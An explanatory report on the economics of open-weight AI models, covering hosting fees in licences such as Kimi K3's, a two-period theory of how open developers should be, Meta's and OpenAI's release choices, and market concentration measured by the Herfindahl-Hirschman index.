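Independent hosts earn money from models that other companies paid to train. Suppose a developer spends $500 million training a model. If it keeps the weights private and sells through a cloud on the terms of the earlier example, it keeps $4.50 per million tokens and recovers its money after 111 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights and sells at the open model's price of $2.50, it keeps $1.00 and needs 500 trillion. If rival hosts push the price down to $1.75, it keeps $0.25 and needs 2,000 trillion. Those hosts have no training costs to recover, and their sales don't help the developer recover its own.

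A developer gains a little from being the only seller of a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3 for about two weeks. The longer-lasting harm of publishing is that rivals can copy the model, adapt it, or turn the technology behind it into a commodity. Fortune (2025) gives this as the reason most leading developers keep their models private. A company that releases weights anyway must expect to earn something elsewhere or later.

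### What a developer can gain

Alibaba charges companies to run its Qwen models on its cloud through a service called Model Studio. IBM does the same with its Granite models on its watsonx.ai platform. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Fasheng Xu and three co-authors, cites a Hugging Face count from August 2026 of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. Each could bring Alibaba a customer who also needs storage and chips. But a company whose data already sits with Amazon will probably run its Qwen derivative there, so releasing the weights earns Alibaba the most where its cloud is already strong.

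Moonshot had customers it could not serve. When a developer's servers are full, it loses no revenue when another host sells tokens from its model, because it could not have made those sales itself. Kyle Chan told Krywko that American export controls, in force since 2022, have left Chinese developers short of chips and made open weights more attractive to them, though he does not think the controls fully explain the strategy. The drawback is that other hosts will still be selling K3 once Moonshot has enough chips, and Moonshot cannot withdraw the weights.

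Instead of publishing K3's weights, Moonshot could have licensed the model privately to a few clouds and collected a commission, as Anthropic does with Claude. Such deals take time to negotiate, and many foreign buyers would hesitate to depend on a closed Chinese model. Anyone can run published weights on a server they trust.

Meta had a different reason. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's, because Meta does not depend on selling access to models. A good free model also limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for similar work. Meta may even benefit from lower prices as a buyer, since it uses Google's Gemini on a large scale. But Anthropic raised its top price anyway, and Llama's small share of spending suggests that by 2026 it was putting little pressure on rivals' prices.

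The remaining benefits are harder to measure. Outsiders who adapt a model publish their methods and report its faults, and the developer can use both in its next model. A well-known release may also attract engineers, who can study a company's work before applying. But a release can also damage a developer's reputation. Fortune (2026) recalls that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its test scores, and that the downloadable version did worse. Outsiders can catch this much more easily when the weights are public.

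### A theory of openness in two periods

Xu and colleagues ask how open a developer should be if openness wins customers now but makes it easier for them to leave. Their theory includes an incumbent developer, a deployer that builds an application on its model, the application's users, and an entrant developer whose model arrives in the second period. "Openness" is a scale that covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. These matter to the extent that, together, they reduce the deployer's cost of adapting the model.

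In the first period, the incumbent chooses how open to make its model and whether to charge a high or low fee per unit of use. The deployer then decides how much work to put into the application. More work makes a better application, which people use more. The deployer earns revenue on each unit of use and pays the fee out of it. In the second period, the entrant offers its own model at the low fee, and the deployer picks one of the two models and adapts it.

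Adapting a model to reach application quality Q costs:

first period: c × Q² ÷ (1 + openness)

second period, staying: c × Q² ÷ [(1 + k × first-period use) × (1 + openness)]

second period, switching: c × Q² ÷ [(1 + incumbent's first-period openness) × (1 + entrant's openness)]

Here c sets the general level of costs, and k is the strength of learning, or how much the deployer's experience with the incumbent's model cuts the cost of adapting that model again. This experience does not make the entrant's model less costly to adapt, but whatever the incumbent published in the first period does, because the deployer can reuse the tools and configurations.

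In the second period nobody has a later rival to fear, so both developers open fully, and the incumbent has to match the low fee. The deployer therefore stays if

k × first-period use ≥ incumbent's first-period openness

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. The table uses the paper's formulas and illustrative values. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5. The units are arbitrary.

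| | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of learning (k) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| First-period use | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Incumbent's profit over both periods | 7.8 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Second-period supplier | Entrant | Incumbent | Incumbent |

When learning is weak, the deployer will leave anyway, so the incumbent opens fully to maximize use, charges the high fee, and lets the deployer go (Harvest). When learning is somewhat stronger, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, so the incumbent publishes less to make the entrant's model more expensive to adopt (Defend). When learning is strong, the incumbent publishes nearly everything and cuts its fee instead. The deployer then uses the model so much that the experience it gains keeps it from leaving (Dominate). Openness therefore falls and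 then rises as learning gets stronger.

### Why required openness can raise fees

If a government requires full openness, nothing changes under Harvest. Under Defend, the fee stays the same and the deployer adapts more in both periods, so welfare (the sum of all the companies' profits and the users' benefit) always rises. In the example with k at 0.20, welfare rises from 56 to 154. The incumbent had been restricting openness to earn about 1% more profit than it would have under Harvest.

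Under Dominate, the requirement can do harm. The incumbent charged a low fee only because heavy use would stop the deployer from leaving. Full openness makes the entrant so attractive that the deployer leaves no matter what the incumbent charges, so the incumbent raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. With k at 0.26, first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1. The deployer gains in the second period because the entrant's model is cheaper to adapt, but this offsets only part of the loss, and total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

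In the paper's illustration, the trap occurs only in a narrow range, when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the analysis covers. The openness requirement raises welfare for every k from 0.19 to 0.257. Other parameter values could widen the trap's range, but with these values a regulator who did not know k would do better to require openness.

Of Xu and colleagues' assumptions, the one that matters most for open-weight models is that the incumbent controls the fee. Their reference case is Alibaba's Qwen on Model Studio, but if Alibaba raised its price, any other host could sell the same Qwen model for less, as hosts did with V4 Flash when DeepSeek raised its price in August. A developer cannot combine full openness with a high fee once it has released the weights under a permissive licence. The theory is a better fit for a closed developer deciding how much documentation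 and tooling to publish than for a developer deciding whether to publish weights.

The trap also depends on experience being tied to one family of models. In an extension where the deployer can carry some of its experience over to the entrant, the incumbent has more trouble keeping the deployer, and the trap can disappear. Customers of routers and gateways seem to be in that position because they change models often. A company that has built its tools around one model's behaviour is closer to the main case. The trap also disappears if what the incumbent publishes is of little use with a rival's model, and this happens before the incumbent stops restricting openness.

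Two more assumptions limit what a policymaker can take from the result. The first is that the two models are equally capable, whereas in practice differences in ability drive most of the spending. The second is that training costs nothing, so the theory cannot address the most obvious objection to required openness, that developers might not train the next model. Xu and colleagues do let the entrant decide whether to pay to enter. In their example, requiring openness raises welfare at intermediate entry costs, because it brings in a rival that the incumbent would have kept out, but it can still lower welfare when entry is cheap.

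### Mergers and subsidies in the same theory

If the incumbent and the deployer merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged company opens the model fully because its application cannot switch to another model. Adaptation rises in the first period, but in the second period the application has to stay on the company's model even if the entrant's would be cheaper to adapt.

With the example's numbers, the merger raises the two companies' combined profit once k passes about 0.12, but it raises welfare only above about 0.18. Between those values, the companies would want to merge even though the merger would reduce welfare, mostly by making the application worse in the second period. The loss is smaller if the merged company may still use the rival's model for some of its work. It therefore makes sense for a competition authority to ask about access to other developers' models when a developer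 buys a deployer, or when a cloud provider and a developer sign an exclusive deal.

A subsidy can also backfire. Suppose the government pays the deployer 0.5 per unit of use, and the fees are 0.8 and 2.5. The subsidy increases use, which makes the high fee more attractive to the incumbent. Within a narrow band of k, the incumbent switches from Dominate to Defend, and the deployer pays 2.0 (the 2.5 fee less the subsidy) instead of 0.8, for a less open model. At a lower k, the same subsidy can move the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, and then both developers, the deployer and the users all gain, before counting what the government spent.

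### Estimates from Hugging Face

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) try to measure what developers get from openness. They count how many outside developers on Hugging Face built on each of 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI every month between July 2023 and October 2025. They score each model on the openness of its weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference, and average the six scores.

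More open models attracted more developers, but the effect was smaller for more capable models. For a model of median ability, raising one of the six openness scores by half a point, for example by replacing a restrictive licence with a standard one, is associated with nearly 40% higher odds that a developer picks it. The effect reaches zero at about 0.43 on Jamison and Yu's ability scale, on which the best model in the sample scores 0.575. They suggest that large models are too expensive for most people to run themselves, so the freedom to do so is worth less.

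They also find that a model with more outside developers tends to have a better successor. An extra hundred developers are associated with a gain of 0.05 in the next model's ability, about the same as making that model four and a half times larger. This result is based on 62 pairs of models from a handful of companies and is only weakly significant. A company with good engineers would produce both a popular model and a better successor even if it learned nothing from outsiders.

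Their main result is that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Future gains, from better models that attract more users, have to cover the rest. Of the four companies they estimate separately, only Alibaba has a short-term gain clearly above zero, as one would expect of the company that sells cloud services. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

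The headline figure needs more caution than the ranking of companies. Nobody can observe what openness costs a developer, so Jamison and Yu infer it. They assume that each outside developer is worth 2.5 units to the company today, ignore the future, and find the costs that would make the observed openness the best choice. Holding those costs fixed, they then estimate how much of them today's benefits explain. This gives a new estimate of 0.03 for an outside developer's value today, about 80 times lower than the 2.5 they assumed. When they tried to repeat the steps until the two values agreed, the calculation was unstable.

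Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changes the size of every estimate, but the future still accounts for most of the benefit, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the estimate of future benefits tends to include whatever today's benefits fail to explain, including motives the study leaves out, such as pushing down a rival's prices or pleasing a government. It is plausible that the immediate benefits of openness rarely outweigh what the developer gives up, but there is much less evidence that better successors make up the difference.

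### Meta's changes of course

Jamison and Yu find that Meta was strongly oriented towards the future, but their data end in October 2025, when all the Meta models in their sample were from the Llama family. Six months later, Meta released Muse Spark without the weights, and few people could use it outside Meta's own products. If Meta had been investing in a community of outside developers, it gave up much of that investment rather quickly.

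Other explanations don't fit the change well either. Meta still relied on advertising, so the 2024 argument for giving models away still applied. Jamison and Yu cite Habibi's finding that developers have less reason to release weights as a model nears the best available, because they could sell it for more. But a Meta executive conceded that Muse Spark trailed its rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in some respects, according to Quartz (2026). Meta said at the time that it hoped to open later versions.

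Meta's plans to sell its models may explain more. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that in July 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1, priced below its competitors' models, and the Meta Model API, its first paid service for accessing its own models. A company that charges for access has the usual reason to keep its weights private.

Yet on 10 August Meta returned to open weights. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models for laptops, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that Washington should help American open models compete with Chinese ones instead of restricting foreign models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted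 to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument for government support. PPC Land points out that the essay never mentions advertising, although Meta pays for its AI computing out of advertising revenue of $59.36 billion a quarter.

Meta kept its promise in October by publishing Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. Three days earlier, it had launched Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Alexandr Wang, whom Meta hired to build up its AI laboratory, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. This fits Habibi's account much better than Meta's actions in April did, because Meta released the weights of a model once it had a better one and kept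 the one it might sell at a premium.

Patience doubts that the split will work, because Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force through which to sell Muse Wonder, and because Muse Spark Open will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs. He also thinks Meta makes no money directly from either model. This is slightly overstated, since Meta has a paid service and Muse Spark Open's licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Meta. But Meta is weak in corporate sales, which also gives it a reason to publish weights. Baseten, Fireworks, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI all offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and Meta would have needed years to build that many sales channels itself.

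### OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the developers that release their best

OpenAI sells access to its models, so it could not justify releasing weights as Meta did, by saying that models were not its business. In August 2025 it nonetheless released its two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone host them without paying, and kept its flagship models closed. Because the open models were weaker, they competed mainly with other open models and with OpenAI's own cheapest ones. OpenAI gave up some income from those cheaper models to get onto Amazon's cloud, which could not yet sell its closed GPT models, and it risked very little of its income from difficult work.

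Xu and colleagues' theory doesn't cover such a release, because in it the incumbent always collects a fee. The developers of gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open each published a model that others could sell without doing much harm to the developer's own business. Google does much the same with Gemma, and Amazon had little to protect when it released Ergo because its closed models had sold poorly.

Moonshot is the exception, since K3 was its strongest model when it released the weights. The company was short of chips, smaller than its American rivals and unable to reach many foreign customers directly, so it gave up fewer sales than OpenAI would have by publishing GPT-5.6 Sol. Those conditions may not last. If Moonshot gets the computing power it needs and a model that buyers will pay extra for, it will have the same reasons to hold back its best model that Meta had in October. It already wants the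 largest hosts to pay for K3.

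## Licences that charge the platforms for hosting

A new clause in Kimi K3's licence lets Moonshot ask the largest hosts to pay. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, came under the MIT licence with one added condition, that very large products display the model's name, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. K3's licence keeps that condition and adds one for companies that sell access to the model, and Moonshot no longer calls it a modified MIT licence.

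### The Kimi K3 licence

The Kimi K3 licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge. Its second clause sets a condition for "Model as a Service" businesses, which give others access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. This definition covers an ordinary paid service where the customer writes the prompts, but not a finished product with K3 built into particular features or a service that only relays requests to models hosted by others.

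A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or any affiliate runs such a business and the group's total revenue, from K3 or any other source, passes $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling model access and needs no agreement. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs one before it sells any K3 tokens.

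A large host needs the agreement before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose". The clause also covers models derived from K3, so a host cannot avoid the requirement by selling only a fine-tuned version. The licence sets no price, so Moonshot can ask for any amount or refuse an agreement.

The third clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to show the name "Kimi K3" prominently. The fourth exempts internal use, meaning any use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A bank with billions in revenue can therefore run K3 for its own staff without asking permission. Customers who get K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners" are exempt too, so they need not check their revenue against the thresholds.

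Fireworks, with $1 billion in annualised revenue, needs an agreement, but OpenRouter does not because it is a relay. A coding product that embeds K3 is not a host, but it has to display the model's name if it is large enough and runs the model itself. Huxiu points out that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, so in China the clause mostly affects the big clouds.

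Elsewhere it affects nearly everyone who might host the model. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. K3's size also leaves few exempt hosts, because renting the 64 or more chips that Moonshot recommends costs at least $2 million a year, a large risk for a company with less than $20 million in revenue.

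### What other developers ask for

| Model | Whose revenue counts | Threshold | What a company above it must do | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The whole group, if any part of it sells model access | $20 million in 12 months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot | Internal use, finished products, relaying, smaller hosts |
| Qwen3.8-Max | The whole group, if it sells model access or an AI work assistant | $50 million in 12 months | Get a separate licence from Alibaba | Internal use, specialised AI tools, smaller hosts |
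| GLM-5.3 | The whole group, if any part of it sells model access | $10 billion in 12 months | Pass a security review by Z.ai | Finished products, relaying, all but the largest hosts |
| MiniMax M3 | The products or services that use the model | $20 million a year | Get written authorisation from MiniMax | Non-commercial use; smaller commercial users send a notice and display the name |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | None | Nothing | Everything the MIT licence allows |

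Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max apply to makers of "AI work assistants" as well as to hosts, eWeek reported in August 2026. Alibaba's licence for a later model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, defines these assistants as independent products mainly for coding or office work, and lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. A translation tool or a shopping assistant falls outside the definition. Alibaba is evidently protecting its own products as well as its hosting income. It also left some features out of the published weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which handle only text and lack the million-token context window, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

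Alibaba restricts its flagship and one of its smaller models. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 is under Apache 2.0, but Flash-Next, a preview of the next design with about 125 billion parameters, has the strictest terms of the three. Any host or work-assistant business, whatever its revenue, needs a licence to use it commercially.

Z.ai released earlier GLM flagships under MIT, but GLM-5.3's licence has a new clause under which it asks the very largest hosts for a security review instead of a payment. Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that the English text does not define "affiliates", which leaves companies unsure whether the clause applies to them. The Italian site noze concludes in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* that the licence works like MIT for anyone smaller than a hyperscaler. Z.ai decides the scope of the review, so it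 could still use the review to bargain with Microsoft or Amazon. The security reason is believable, however, because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

MiniMax counts only the revenue of products that use M3, so a cloud provider selling $5 million of M3 a year would probably only have to display the model's name and send MiniMax a one-time notice by email. The licence is stricter in other ways, as it prohibits any military use and applies the authorisation rule to all commercial products, not only to hosting. It is still less restrictive than the licence for MiniMax's M2.7, released in April 2026, which nobody could use commercially without written permission.

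The most severe recent example comes from the European company Mistral. In December 2025 it withheld all rights to its Devstral 2 coding model from any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, as Willison records in his posts on unusual licences. Such companies cannot use the model even internally.

Brand and Lambert wrote in September that Western developers were adopting standard open licences while the leading Chinese developers were becoming more restrictive. Within three months, Meta and Amazon had released their strongest open-weight models with hosting clauses that used the same $20 million threshold as K3. Developers restrict the models from which hosts could earn substantial revenue, and a developer's nationality now explains little about its licences.

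### Moonshot's agreements and talks

In August 2026, Moonshot was negotiating to let Microsoft, Amazon and Google host K3 in return for up to 30% of the revenue, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Its three unnamed sources said the talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal. The companies had yet to agree on the split, access to data, and how Moonshot would audit the number of tokens each cloud sold. Without an audit, a developer paid a share of sales has to trust the host's own figures.

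People's Daily Online's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) still described the deals as under discussion on 1 September, and neither Moonshot nor the three clouds appear to have announced one since. Microsoft's customers could already use K3 by 30 July, through Fireworks on Microsoft's Foundry service, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). If Fireworks does the hosting and Microsoft only passes requests on, Microsoft may not need its own agreement.

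Smaller companies have signed agreements. Chinasoft, a Chinese IT services company, disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement in July without giving the split. Huxiu reports that Paddy Srinivasan, chief executive of the cloud company DigitalOcean, confirmed a paid agreement that includes help with running the model efficiently and early access to Moonshot's next models. A host may be willing to pay for this help and early access even without the licence clause, since a few weeks' head start on a new model is an advantage when rivals will soon sell the same weights.

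Customers of a hosting partner can end up with fewer rights than people who download the model. Databricks, a data-processing company, forbids customers of its Kimi service to use the models or their outputs to build anything that competes with Kimi. The K3 licence contains no such ban.

A contract also exposes a host to political risk, as American officials are considering restrictions on Moonshot. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that courts might treat downloading weights as an exempt transfer of information. But signing an agreement and paying a share of revenue is plainly a transaction, which the government has clearer powers to block.

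### The effect on a host's profit and price

In the earlier example, a host sells an open-weight model for $2.50 per million tokens, spends $1.50 on serving and keeps $1.00. If it owes the developer 30% of sales, it pays $0.75 and keeps $0.25.

To get its $1.00 back, the host has to raise the price until 70% of it covers the serving cost and the old profit:

price = (serving cost + profit) ÷ (1 − fee) = ($1.50 + $1.00) ÷ 0.70 = $3.57

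The customer pays $1.07 more, all of which goes to the developer. The host earns less than before because customers buy less at the higher price. At an elasticity of 1, use falls by 30% and the host earns $0.70 for every $1.00 it earned before.

Even without the fee, strong competition would stop hosts from keeping $1.00, because it pushes the price towards the serving cost. A 30% fee on revenue raises the lowest sustainable price by 43%, from $1.50 to $2.14 ($1.50 ÷ 0.70). A small host exempt from the fee could charge less than $2.14, but would face a sudden bill if its revenue grew past the threshold. With $19 million in revenue, all from K3, it would owe nothing. At $21 million, it would owe 30% of the full amount, or $6.3 million, unless Moonshot charged the fee only on sales above the threshold.

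Moonshot also sells K3 itself and pays no fee. If its serving cost were also $1.50, it could charge $2.14, the price at which other hosts only break even, and still make $0.64. But it would gain little by taking their customers this way, because if another host served them, Moonshot would collect the same $0.64 in fees without using its own scarce chips.

For K3, a 30% fee probably hurts an efficient host less than in the example. SemiAnalysis estimated the serving cost in long agent sessions at $0.038 or $0.103 per million tokens, depending on the chip. In early October, two of the cheapest hosts charged $0.22 and $0.45 per million tokens for repeated input, the cheapest kind of token. After a 30% fee, they would keep $0.15 and $0.32 on those tokens, and far more on output. Those cost estimates are for a large cloud with busy chips, though. A small host whose chips are mostly idle could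 lose money with or without a fee.

### Do K3's hosts all charge the same?

On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, OpenRouter offered the model from seven hosts, and Willison found that most of them charged Moonshot's own prices of $3 for input and $15 for output. A user on K3's Hugging Face discussion page blamed the licence, arguing that there will be little competition on price if every host needs Moonshot's permission. The next day, Telnyx (2026) charged slightly less for input, at $2.70.

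By 5 October the hosts' prices had diverged. ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* listed 26 hosts, with input from $0.65 and output from $9.00, 78% and 40% below Moonshot's launch prices. The hosts with the cheapest input still charged $13 to $15 for output, so the saving depends on the ratio of input to output. At Relace, which had the cheapest input, a job with ten tokens of new input for each token of output cost 57% less than at Moonshot's launch prices, while a job with equal amounts of each cost only 24% less.

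Low prices sometimes came with poor service. Relace was available only 90% of the time, and InferenceNet, the second cheapest for input, took almost a minute to start a reply. A company that needed dependable service would have had a narrower range of prices to choose from.

Identical prices at launch are weak evidence against the licence. Hosts of GLM-5.3 owe Z.ai no fee, yet Featherless charges the launch price of $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, and many others still charged that output price in late November. New hosts seem to copy the developer's price first and cut it later. GLM-5.3 prices did fall further, to 68% below the launch price for output at the cheapest endpoint, but over three months instead of ten weeks, and far more hosts can run that model. The October prices show that requiring Moonshot's permission did not stop hosts from undercutting it. Nobody outside the agreements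 knows which hosts pay a fee, so the prices cannot show how much lower they would have been without one.

### What happened when database companies tried this

MongoDB and Elastic gave away the code of their database and search software and earned money from hosting and support. Large cloud providers could sell the same software as a service without paying its developers. In October 2018 MongoDB moved to a licence under which anyone selling the software as a service must publish the code of everything used to run that service. Large cloud providers would not do that, so in practice they had to buy a commercial licence or do without the software.

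Amazon offered substitutes instead of accepting these licences. In January 2019 it launched DocumentDB, which accepts MongoDB's commands but runs on Amazon's own code. When Elastic changed its licence in 2021, Amazon took the last open version and kept developing it under the name OpenSearch. When Redis, another database company, changed its licence in 2024, Amazon, Google and others backed a copy called Valkey.

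Elastic returned to an open-source licence in 2024 and Redis in May 2025, as Willison records. Both chose the AGPL, which lets anyone host the software as long as they publish their changes to it. MongoDB kept its restrictive licence and did well, mostly from its own hosting service, which customers can run on any of the three large clouds. Alibaba's cloud signed a licensing agreement with MongoDB in 2019, and Alibaba now itself asks major users of its own model for a share of revenue.

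K3's licence is harder for a cloud to avoid than Elastic's. Amazon's engineers could continue Elastic's code from the last free version, but continuing from Kimi K2 would mean paying for a great deal of training. But a cloud that refuses Moonshot's terms can offer DeepSeek or GLM instead, and it does not have to wait long for something better than K3. Amazon also has its own alternative, Ergo, though nothing indicates that K3's fee prompted it. Clouds pay for a model when customers ask for it by name, and Moonshot can charge only while K3 or its successor is clearly ahead of the free alternatives.

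### Does the fee pay for more open models?

The bank Goldman Sachs calls this idea "paid weights" (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). A hosting fee would let developers earn money when other companies host their models, while keeping the weights open. In the earlier example of a model that cost $500 million to train, a fee of $0.75 per million tokens would recover the training cost once hosts had sold 667 trillion tokens, about three weeks of OpenRouter's total traffic in November.

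The fees developers collect are probably still small. Moonshot's annualised revenue was above $200 million this spring, according to Fortune (2026). To earn another $200 million from a 30% fee, it would need hosts to sell $667 million of K3 a year, two thirds of what Fireworks takes in from all its models. Huxiu concludes that the licences have so far given developers a chance to negotiate with platforms rather than a significant income.

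A developer can also earn money without charging hosts. Zhipu, which released its flagship models under the MIT licence until GLM-5.3, had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025, nearly three quarters of it from installing models on customers' own premises. In early 2026 it raised the prices of its online service by 83%, and use grew by 400%. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence and raised its own prices. Moonshot may lack the sales force needed to win installation contracts and enough chips to serve its own customers.

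Moonshot's case for charging is therefore stronger than most. It could not have served K3's users on its own, and its first, closed Kimi model attracted so little interest that the company switched to open weights. If Moonshot would not have published K3's weights without the fee, buyers are better off with it. They can run the model for their own staff for free, and by October they had 26 hosts to choose from.

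Requiring hosts to get the developer's permission could do more harm than the fee. A 30% charge raises the price floor by a known amount, and hosts can still compete above it. But a developer that can refuse hosts could also admit only a few, turn away those that cut prices, or set a minimum price in the agreement. Nothing suggests that Moonshot has done any of this, and the October prices are evidence that it hasn't. However, the agreements are private, and Moonshot competes with the hosts that need its permission.

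Requiring hosts to get permission also weakens the protection that published weights normally give customers. When DeepSeek raised its price for V4 Flash, buyers could move to hosts that needed nobody's approval. If Moonshot raised its fee or declined to renew agreements, K3's larger hosts would have to pass on the cost or stop selling the model. A company running K3 on its own machines for its own staff would be unaffected, but few companies can afford the machines.

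## Market concentration and access to models

A developer that can refuse or charge hosts has more power over buyers when they have few other models to turn to. Competition authorities usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = (share of firm 1)² + (share of firm 2)² + ... + (share of firm n)²

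The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms disproportionate weight. A single firm with the whole market produces an index of 10,000, while a hundred firms with 1% each produce an index of 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 and moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800.

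### A worked example

Suppose three closed developers receive all spending on models, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. Customers then move 40% of their spending to open-weight models from four developers, 10% to each. Each closed developer loses the same proportion of its share, which leaves them with 30%, 18% and 12%. The index falls to 1,768, just below the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

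That calculation counts each sale toward the company that trained the model, but under a permissive licence the money goes to the host. The index for the companies that customers pay is 1,568 if eight hosts split the open-weight sales equally, and 2,968 if one large cloud makes all of them.

Suppose that every model, open or closed, runs on servers rented from three clouds with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. Customers who change models still use the same clouds in the same proportions, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for clouds stays at 3,800. Concentration in the market for the chips in those servers doesn't change either.

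| Whose share the index counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the model | 3,800 | 1,768 |
| The company the customer pays, with eight equal hosts | 3,800 | 1,568 |
| The company the customer pays, with one host | 3,800 | 2,968 |
| The cloud that owns the servers | 3,800 | 3,800 |

### Chips, clouds, model sales and routers

Published figures often give only the combined share of a few firms. Those firms add the least to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index when they are equal in size, so n firms with a combined share of S add at least S² ÷ n.

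Bresnick and his co-authors report that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design nearly all of the AI chips in data centres. If "nearly all" means 95%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chips is at least 95² ÷ 4, or about 2,260, which is its value if the four firms have equal shares. The true figure must be well above that, because Nvidia is far larger than AMD.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 29%, 20% and 13% of the cloud services market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. These shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 1,410. By this measure the market is only moderately concentrated, but the figures cover every kind of cloud service, including storage and ordinary web hosting. A company that needs thousands of the newest AI chips has fewer providers to choose from.

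Sales of closed models are more concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of models through paid APIs. Menlo's breakdown, published in December 2025, was 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Those shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,770.

Menlo and the article's author, Hrant Kostanyan, both have an interest in the 88% figure being high. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the largest of the three providers, and gains if investors see it as the leader. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, which gains if readers find the closed providers too powerful. The estimate also leaves out models that companies run on their own servers. Other data still show that a few companies receive most of the spending. On Vercel's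 gateway in July 2026, Anthropic alone had 65% of spending, which gives a concentration index of at least 4,225.

Routers are harder to measure because they overlap with direct sales. Even OpenRouter handled at most about 1% of the model market in 2025, and customers can replace a router with free software. A dominant router would matter mainly if it favoured particular hosts.

Open-weight models had 4% of American companies' spending on models in Menlo's 2026 survey. If that money would otherwise have gone to closed developers in proportion to their size, open-weight models have cut each closed developer's share by 4% and the concentration index by about 8% (1 − 0.96²). Measured in tokens, open models had 19%, and the same calculation lowers the closed developers' part of the index by about a third. Closed developers may also charge less to keep customers from switching to open models, and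 neither figure includes that effect.

Spending on open-weight models is highly concentrated. In the survey, Kimi received 61% of it, DeepSeek 15% and Llama 7%, and these three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of almost 4,000. American companies that have left the three big closed providers have mostly moved to a single Chinese developer, the maker of Kimi.

In *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects open weights to keep a few developers from controlling the whole market, while chip companies, clouds or application makers collect most of the profit. Earlier open software had a similar effect. He points out that Linux, which is free, runs around 90% of public cloud infrastructure, yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud business. Google's Android is also open, and Google earns its money from the search and app store it places on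 top. Ramakrishnan runs an AI insurance business that gains from wider use of AI, whether open or closed.

### What competition authorities have said

In July 2024, FTC staff wrote that open-weight models could drive innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice. A year earlier they had warned about companies that are "open first, closed later", which attract developers and data with an open product, then close it once customers find it hard to leave. Published weights limit this tactic because the developer cannot take them back. But the developer can withhold the weights of its next model, as Meta did for several months in 2026.

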